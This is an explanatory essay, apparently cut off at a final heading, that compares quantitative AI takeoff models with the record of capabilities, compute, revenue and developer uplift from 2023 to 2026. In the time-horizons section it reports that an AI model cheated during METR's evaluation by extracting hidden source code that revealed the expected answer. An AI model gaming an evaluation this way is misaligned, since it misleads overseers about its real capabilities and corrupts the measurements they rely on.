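# How the Predictions of AI Takeoff Models Compare with the Record of 2023–2026

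## How a takeoff model produces a prediction that can be checked

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) grow as AI systems take over AI research and other work. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or research may run short of something that AI cannot supply. The outcome depends on the size of these effects, which a takeoff model tries to quantify.

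Once a modeller has put numbers on the assumptions in a takeoff model, the model also makes predictions about the years before any takeoff. These include how much computing power developers will use in a given year, how well their systems will score on tests, how long a task those systems can finish and how much revenue they will bring in. Anyone can then compare the predictions for 2023 to 2026 with what happened.

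The models fall into three families. In compute-centric models, such as the one in Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), capabilities rise continuously with computing power and better algorithms until they reach an assumed requirement for automating all cognitive work. Dated scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, describe a sequence of events and attach forecasts to particular months. In economic growth models, such as GATE from the research institute Epoch AI, economic output pays for further computing power, so investment is a result of the model. Measuring "takeoff speed" requires a definition. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

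### The loop and its equation

AI developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run their systems. They also improve their software, which raises software efficiency (S), the capability that a unit of compute yields relative to a base year. If S has risen from 1 to 4, a developer can train an equally capable system with a quarter of the compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by S, so it counts better algorithms as if they were more chips.

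AI systems speed up research by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas. Faster research raises S, which gives the developer more capable systems, or more copies of the existing ones on the same chips. The developer then uses these for research, which completes the loop.

Most of the models describe this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. In the form that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use, with S for the technology and E for research input, it reads:

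growth rate of S = a · E^λ · S^(−β)

The constant a sets the units. The exponent λ measures how strongly the growth rate of S responds to effort at a given moment. Doubling E multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as S grows. Each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^β, so if β is positive and effort stays constant, the growth rate falls as S grows.

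The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort. Suppose E grows at a steady rate. S then settles into steady growth too, at the point where the gain from extra effort exactly cancels the loss from harder ideas, which is where λ times the growth of E equals β times the growth of S. Rearranged, r is the growth of S divided by the growth of E, or the number of doublings of software efficiency gained per doubling of research input. (Under steady growth, cumulative input doubles as often as current input, so the same figure holds for both.)

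*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assumes that E is proportional to S when AI does all the research and the stock of compute stays fixed. This is simple to justify if S means efficiency in running AI, because software that needs half the compute per automated researcher allows twice as many researchers. The assumption is less secure if S means efficiency in training, because the gain then comes as smarter researchers, and the modeller has to decide how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Existing estimates of r nevertheless use training efficiency.

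If E is proportional to S, the growth rate of S equals a constant times S^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises with S if λ exceeds β (r is above 1), falls if r is below 1, and stays constant if r is exactly 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) frames the same question as whether feedback loops outweigh diminishing returns.

If β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, a rise of about 7%. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.1), a fall of about 7%.

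| λ | β | r | Growth rate after each doubling of S | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | up 7% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | unchanged | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | down 7% | 1.07 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | up 15% | 0.87 |

The first and last rows have the same r but different speeds because r determines only whether progress accelerates, while how sharply it accelerates depends on the gap λ − β. At a gap of 0.1, software efficiency must rise ten-billion-fold before growth is ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues do the same calculation with a gap of 0.39 and need a rise of only about 370-fold. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, growth becomes ten times as fast after about five years with a gap of 0.1 and about a year and a half with a gap of 0.39. Taken literally, the model sends S to infinity in finite time whenever r is above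 1. Physical limits rule this out, so r must eventually drop below 1.

All this assumes full automation. While people still do part of the work, doubling S less than doubles research input. If E rises only with the square root of S, acceleration requires r to exceed 2, and the λ = 0.6 case, which accelerated under full automation, slows by 13% with every doubling. Cunningham and colleagues state the general condition as a product of three terms: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to software efficiency. Progress accelerates without additional people or chips only if the product exceeds 1. Below that, progress can hold its pace only if companies keep adding them.

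### What goes into research input

Research input has two main ingredients, labour and compute for experiments, and AI changes the amount of labour. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up the people it helps. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives a simple formula for the effect on labour. If AI handles a fraction f of the tasks and people concentrate on the rest, human labour L counts as L/(1−f), so automating half the tasks doubles it.

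AI speeds up research as a whole by less than it speeds up coding. Kwa's equation raises labour to a power α and experimental compute to a power ζ, then multiplies the two. He puts α between roughly 0.1 and 0.35. At α = 0.25, doubling labour raises research output by only 19%. Coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers) and research uplift (the factor by which it speeds up AI research as a whole) therefore need separate names, because a company can truthfully report a large coding uplift when its research uplift is small.

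The effect of adding labour without adding compute depends on how well each input can substitute for the other. In Kwa's equation, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Other models use what economists call a constant elasticity of substitution formula, in which a parameter ρ sets how well one input replaces the other. If ρ is negative, there is a limit to how much adding one input alone can raise output. According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, at ρ = −0.2 an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI labour would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. With equal weights on the two inputs and compute held fixed, the maximum speedup is 2 to the power 1/|ρ|, which is 32 at ρ = −0.2 and 2 at ρ = −1. Modest changes in ρ, which is hard to measure, therefore change the prediction greatly.

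### From effective compute to something measurable

Nobody observes S or effective compute directly, so to produce a checkable number, a model must also assume how effective compute maps to a quantity that someone records.

The predicted benchmark score can be a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same number of points. If software efficiency (S) triples and training compute quadruples in a year in a takeoff model, effective compute grows twelvefold, or about 3.6 doublings, and the predicted gain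 is 16 points.

Suppose the index then gains only 10 points. If compute did quadruple, the shortfall could mean that software efficiency grew by about a sixth when it should have tripled, which would be a serious failure of the loop. It could also mean that software efficiency tripled as predicted, but each doubling of effective compute added only 2.8 points. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Software and compute also may not be interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Hans Gundlach and co-workers that algorithmic progress has been larger at large scales of compute, and they describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough compute to exploit them.

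Predicting time horizons requires more assumptions. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The modeller must choose how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon requires, whether later doublings get easier, and what horizon corresponds to automating a job. METR gives the example of the AI Futures Model, where changing only the parameter for whether later doublings get easier could move the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. An Automated Coder is an AI for which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this parameter, and leaves horizons out of his own model.

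He maps effective compute directly to the share of research tasks automated, using an S-shaped curve. Across his range for the curve's steepness, going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He also assumes that, at the start of 2026, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold. At those rates, changing only the steepness moves the time this step takes from seven months to twenty.

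Revenue and economic output are even less directly connected to the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which the rest of the economy pays for. Narrow capabilities could accelerate software efficiency without accelerating broad capabilities or the income from them, so a model could predict research progress correctly and still be wrong about revenue.

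A prediction can also be wrong because of the model's inputs. Kwa's model takes the future paths of human labour and compute as given, so an error in either passes into every output. The equation above is also weak on timing, because it assumes that a gain in S helps research immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds an explicit delay before an improvement raises research productivity. Training runs can take three months or more, so a strong feedback loop may produce little acceleration in any single year.

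### What it means for data to constrain a parameter

Data constrain a parameter when they rule out values that the modeller would otherwise have allowed. One way to check this is to draw many sets of parameter values from their plausible ranges, run the model on each, and discard the runs that don't match the record. If β ranged from 0.3 to 1 beforehand and only from 0.4 to 0.5 in the remaining runs, the record has constrained β. A model can fit the record well without this happening, because the remaining runs can still cover the whole range. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the web version of Davidson's model, includes a summary of 10,000 such draws, but it presents them as a forecast and doesn't discard runs that fail to match the record.

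Data can also determine a combination of parameters without determining each one, as steady growth does with λ and β. If research input doubles every year and software efficiency gains 1.2 doublings a year, then r is 1.2, and the first and last rows of the table fit that history equally well. They differ only after automation, when one accelerates by 7% per doubling and the other by 15%. A long, smooth trend is therefore weak evidence about how sharp a takeoff would be.

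Even the estimate of r depends on how research input is measured. Erdil and colleagues discuss computer chess, where one could count the people working on the leading chess engines or all researchers working on game-playing programs. The narrow count often grows faster because it starts from a smaller number. If software efficiency doubles while the narrow count doubles and the broad count rises by 40%, r is 1 using the narrow count and about 2 using the broad one. Worse, they report that often no measure of input fits the data significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect.

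In AI, r is also hard to estimate because compute and software grew together. Chan and colleagues explain that some apparent software progress may have been possible only because compute was rising, and that an estimate of r that ignores this is too high for a world of fixed compute. There is also little data on the feedback loop itself. Kwa judges that testing his model on data from before 2026 is probably not feasible, since AI automated so little research before 2025. Data from 2023 and 2024 can test a modeller's forecasts of compute or benchmark trends much better than forecasts of what happens when AI does the research.

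Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, argue that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment to measure how well research labour and experimental compute substitute for each other, in which a laboratory would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress. They concede that this would be expensive. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expect little from doubling either alone but a great deal from doubling both, their answers imply that AI labour in their laboratory would soon run short of compute.

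## What was observed from 2023 to 2026

The public record consists of time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates of training compute and software efficiency, AI companies' revenue, and measurements of how much AI speeds up the people who build it. Capabilities and revenue grew faster after 2024 than before. These measures differ considerably in reliability, and METR's time horizons, the best known, became much less precise in 2026.

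### Time horizons

METR draws its tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest in the suite of early 2026 about 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and, for most of them, uses the geometric mean of the successful times, a procedure it describes in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then gives an AI model six attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

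probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty. It is not the time the AI spends working, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI models.

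| AI model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
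| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond reliable measurement |

The values down to Opus 4.5 date from January 2026. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that limits how extreme the fitted curve's shape can be. The correction lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. It would probably lower the other recent values too, by amounts well inside their confidence intervals.

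How fast the horizon grows depends on where one starts counting and on which tasks METR includes.

| Period | Doubling time, first suite (170 tasks) | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) | Growth per year on the newer suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

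METR did not retest the AI models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old values in both columns. In the second row, most of the AI models are the same in both columns, yet the trend still became a fifth faster when METR changed the tasks. On the new tasks, METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A takeoff model calibrated to the 89-day figure starts from a much faster trend than one calibrated to the full series. METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day figure.

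The suite also can't measure the most capable models precisely. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the result for Opus 4.6 to eight hours or to 20. The estimate is this sensitive because almost no task in the suite is hard enough to show where the model's abilities end. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%, which implies that b in the equation above is about 0.5. At that value, the model still succeeds on roughly 40% of 30-hour tasks, so the upper end of the interval is very uncertain. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart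 in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The 80% horizon is the better guide for early 2026. It is less affected by this because it depends on shorter tasks, of which METR has more, and it also grew more steadily. Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend line at 50% success, but on it or slightly below it at 80%. Todd used Anthropic's own test results to project an 80% horizon of about six hours for Mythos Preview. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as showing four hours, which is a large advance but smaller than Todd projected.

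Cheating made measurement even harder. When testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public AI model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. OpenAI had the right to review and approve what METR published about this evaluation.

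METR extended the measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and says that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The new figure fits the old series well, because growth at that pace from 12 hours in February would reach about 46 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra. A 3.6-month doubling time means tenfold growth a year, which is slower than the 89-day figure implied but much faster than the trend since 2019.

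The update also tested judgment, where AI models did much worse. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Those results bear on an older objection that METR's main tasks are too tidy. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR (2026) concedes in a note on the measure's limits that most human tasks lasting months require collaboration, which its suite lacked, so it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different absolute levels. OpenAI's own research work offers similar evidence. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that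 in October the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the people whose times set the scale were a small and biased sample. If every human time is double the true value, every horizon is also doubled, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the trend, and METR has few measured times for long tasks that could rule one out. The series is therefore good evidence of fast exponential growth on checkable software tasks, but an unreliable measure of the exact horizon of any system released in 2026.

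### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI draws on 37 benchmarks, so it depends less on the choice of any single task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculates its own version of the index and found a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian news site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Progress may have sped up a little, or the difference may come from the different starting dates or OpenAI's changes to the index.

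Todd reports an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview, which he was told is probably slightly too high. A rise from 150 to 161 in the eight months after GPT-5 works out to 16 or 17 points a year, close to OpenAI's figure. The commentator Zvi reports in *AI #195* that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the index, so the two leading companies were about level.

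Anthropic's own version of the index (AECI) showed a larger jump for Mythos, about six months of progress in two. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic includes more coding and agentic tasks, in which the AI carries out many steps by itself, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's index. A reader of his essay objected that the outside estimate of 161 was converted from Anthropic's scores. If so, the two indices are based on the same measurement of Mythos and differ in which models they compare it with. Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but close to the trend once OpenAI's and Google's models are included. Anthropic had been behind, so part of its jump was catching up.

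The ECI and the time horizons agree fairly well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so the horizon should double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points a year. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rule is based on the same AI models and both measures lean towards programming or mathematics. The ECI is the steadier measure of the general pace, but a one-point gain has no direct meaning in terms of work.

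### Whether progress accelerated

Choosing a starting date after looking at a chart can make progress appear to accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a stricter test, fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, the AI has five attempts to submit working code for each machine-learning problem and cannot use outside tools.

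The simplest curve was a straight line, which represents steady progress. The second used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's first was o1.) The third allowed one break, at a date determined by the fitting procedure. The other five grew steeper over time: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola of the form a + b/(t₀ − t). The hyperbola goes to infinity at the date t₀, much as software efficiency does in the basic takeoff equation when r is above 1.

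A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so the researchers scored the curves on how well they predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first cutoff was June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for METR's horizons. They also dropped observations to check whether the ranking depended on individual data points. Their broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, which included counting only record-setting models and counting all main releases from three large companies.

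Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies had not trained their systems for WeirdML's restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break in the trend with much confidence.

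Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, but notes that several changes arrived within a few months of each other. Companies began to use more compute when their models answer questions, and they relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, which dominate the three accelerating measures. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

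Takeoff models predict that progress will accelerate as AI does AI research. Progress did speed up in 2024, but AI was doing very little AI research then, and a new training method explains the change well enough. The speed-up is therefore only weak evidence for a feedback loop, though the test doesn't rule one out. On any single measure, several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines, so the data were not enough to determine a precise growth rate, let alone whether growth would keep rising.

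If a training method caused the break, its effect might be temporary. The essay *METR Time Horizons* argued early in 2026 that the faster pace would probably end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of training compute and companies could no longer scale it up cheaply. METR's November update reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, and the pace has so far not returned to the old seven months.

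### Training compute and software efficiency

Training compute is the better measured of the two inputs to effective compute. It grew three- to fourfold a year, according to work by Whitfill and colleagues cited in *METR Time Horizons*. The essay assumes that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year.

Researchers usually estimate growth in software efficiency as the growth in capability that compute does not explain. The ECI can be used to make a rough estimate this way. At the 4.5 points per doubling that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to 8.6-fold annual growth in effective compute, and a gain of 16.4 points corresponds to 12.5-fold growth. Dividing by the growth in training compute gives the growth in software efficiency.

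| Basis | Training compute, growth per year | Software efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's assumption for early 2026 | 2.6x | 5x | 13x |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 3x to 4x | 2.5x to 3.3x (implied) | about 10x |
| ECI at 14 points a year | 3x to 4x | 2.2x to 2.9x (implied) | 8.6x (implied) |
| ECI at 16.4 points a year | 3x to 4x | 3.1x to 4.2x (implied) | 12.5x (implied) |

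The estimates of effective compute lie fairly close together, but those of software efficiency range from 2.2-fold to fivefold growth a year, a doubling time of between five and ten and a half months. Of all the series, software efficiency matters most to the theory and is the least reliable. If research input doubles every year, the slowest rate gives a return to research effort r of 1.1 and the fastest gives 2.3, which is a large difference for a takeoff model. The calculation also treats the whole gain from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as software efficiency, although some of it may be a one-off.

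### Revenue and the price of compute

Revenue doesn't depend on the choice of test questions. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the run rates, or recent revenue scaled up to a full year, of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Date | Combined run rate | Annual rate of growth until the next date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 3.1x |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 4.7x |
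| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 7.5x |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | |

Part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the two companies' combined revenue. Todd puts OpenAI's usual growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold, so the combined rate rises with Anthropic's share even if neither company speeds up. Anthropic had a run rate of $1 billion at the start of 2025. With constant growth at both companies, the total should have grown by a factor of between 4 and 5 that year, and it did. At the start of 2026 Anthropic had $9 billion of the $30 billion total, which gives an expected factor of between 5 and 6. The actual rate was 7.5, so some of the acceleration in 2026 came from faster growth at one or both companies.

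Growth may already have slowed. The total nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. You and Bye warn against taking such short intervals literally, because the dates and amounts come from scattered reports. They also say that coding agents, which became much more useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, may have caused a single burst of growth. ChatGPT caused a similar burst in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, followed by threefold growth the next year.

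OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures aren't strictly comparable. When customers buy through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only the share it receives, while Anthropic counts the full price. This inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's and, as Anthropic's share of the total grows, slightly inflates the total's growth. The effect is too small to explain a fiftyfold increase in under three years, so the series is still a reliable measure of the size of the boom. But it tracks capability only loosely, because revenue can also rise when more people adopt existing systems.

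Demand for chips seems to have exceeded supply in early 2026. According to Todd, the price of compute had been falling by about 30% a year as chips became more efficient, but then rose by 30% in four months. He puts the resulting rent of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at around $2 an hour. He treats a lasting rise as one possible sign of takeoff, because it would mean that additional AI labour had become more valuable. Four months is too short to distinguish a lasting rise from a temporary shortage.

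### How much AI speeds up developers

METR ran a trial in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI tools. Developers took 19% longer with AI, a coding uplift of about 0.84x. They had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards believed that it had. Random assignment makes this the cleanest measurement in the record, but the trial covers few people, working on familiar code with tools that companies soon replaced.

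METR repeated the trial with newer tools, and in February 2026 it published results that correspond to an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains why the true figure was probably higher. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. If AI would speed up one of a developer's tasks by 3x and another by 1.1x, and the developer submits only the second, the trial records 1.1x. Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents on different tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer measured their output. METR now considers this form of trial unreliable. The results show that uplift went from negative to positive within about a year, but they put no useful upper limit on it.

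Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers in surveys. Todd reports that in February 2026 its researchers estimated their productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6 at a median of 2x and a mean of 2.5x, and that the geometric mean for Mythos Preview in April was 4x. In a separate survey of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. Nobody had thought that possible for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with respondents.

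There are good reasons to discount the surveys. They were informal, and Todd thinks they over-represent the heaviest users of AI. METR's first trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. From Opus 4.6's time horizons, Todd estimates that it could automate less than half of a researcher's work, which limits the gain to less than 2x under the formula L/(1−f). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true gain in labour productivity at about 1.6x when the surveys gave 4x.

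Todd estimates that a labour gain of 1.6x would speed up overall AI progress by about 1.2x. Kwa's equation gives slightly less, between 1.05x and 1.18x over his range for α. Even if the 4x figure were right, the research uplift would be below 2x by Anthropic's estimate and at most about 1.6x by Kwa's equation. By April 2026, the effect on research was probably real but too small to explain the faster growth in capabilities since 2024. It may have grown quickly after that. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's finding that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

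## Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model grew out of Biological Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy that estimated when very capable AI would arrive. The report used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would lower this requirement at a steady rate while training runs grew, and calculated when training runs would be large enough to meet it. Her median estimate was about 2050, which she later moved to about 2040.

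Cotra's projections did not account for AI helping with research. Davidson (2023) added that feedback in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He multiplied Cotra's estimates of the compute requirement by ten because his target, AI that can do all cognitive work, is more demanding. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, warns on the report's page that some of the content may be outdated.

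### The distance to full automation

Davidson measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. His best guess is that training AI that can do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. The largest training run when he wrote had used about 3 × 10^24, so effective compute had to grow about 300-billion-fold.

Davidson estimates that AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would require 10^32 FLOP. He calls the ratio between the two requirements, ten thousand, the effective FLOP gap. Takeoff lasts roughly as long as it takes effective compute to grow by that factor.

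The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more increases of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. Data on brain size give a smaller estimate. In people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points. Extrapolating to a brain ten times as large gives 120 more points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. If an AI model ten times as large needs 100 times the training compute, the gap is about 100-fold. He considers anything from 10 to 10^8 plausible.

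### How the model crosses it

Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. The model updates all three at each time step. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three constant-elasticity-of-substitution production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and AI labour, and the outputs determine how much compute and automation are available in the next step.

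Investment speeds up at what Davidson calls "wake-up", when AI can automate 6% of tasks and investors recognise its value. The share of the world's AI compute used for the largest training run then roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. Research spending also grows faster, but with diminishing returns, as described by the Jones equation.

| Parameter | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Training compute for all cognitive tasks, with 2020 algorithms | 10^36 FLOP |
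| Training compute for 20% of them | 10^32 FLOP |
| Share of tasks automated at wake-up | 6% |
| World spending on AI compute after wake-up | doubles every 3 years |
| Growth of hardware research inputs, before and after wake-up | 4% and 17% a year |
| Doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative hardware research | 5 |
| Growth of software research inputs, before and after wake-up | 20% and 25% a year |
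| Doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative software research (r) | 1.25 |
| Substitutability between tasks (ρ) | −0.5 |

Automated labour then raises the research inputs. As in Kwa's formula, automating a fraction f of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−f). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people ever did. This helps further, although the tasks still left to people limit the gain. With unlimited AI labour the whole multiplier becomes

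(1/(1−f))^(1 + 1/|ρ|)

At ρ = −0.5 the exponent is 3, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8, depending on how much AI labour is available. Automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64.

Physical capital also limits growth in Davidson's model, because he reserves a fixed share of tasks for it, or for experimental compute in software research. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no additional capital would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold and raise economic output about sixfold. He also assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already do 40% of those in AI research.

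### The predicted dates

With the model's best-guess values, AI can automate all cognitive tasks in 2044, about five years after it can automate 20% of them. Without any automation of research or the economy, the same progress would take about 12 years, so feedback from automation cuts the time by more than half.

The better-known figure of three years comes from a simulation in which Epoch AI drew the parameters at random 10,000 times. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5, and the median date for full automation was 2043. The takeoff was shorter partly because the simulation redrew any set of values implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This reduced the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000.

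Other versions give different dates. The online description gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years. The interactive version's best-guess settings put 20% automation at around 2036 and full automation at around 2040. The report's best guess omits the possibility of training a smaller system and running it for longer on each problem, which Davidson estimates would bring full automation forward by about five years.

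### Compute, spending and software since 2023

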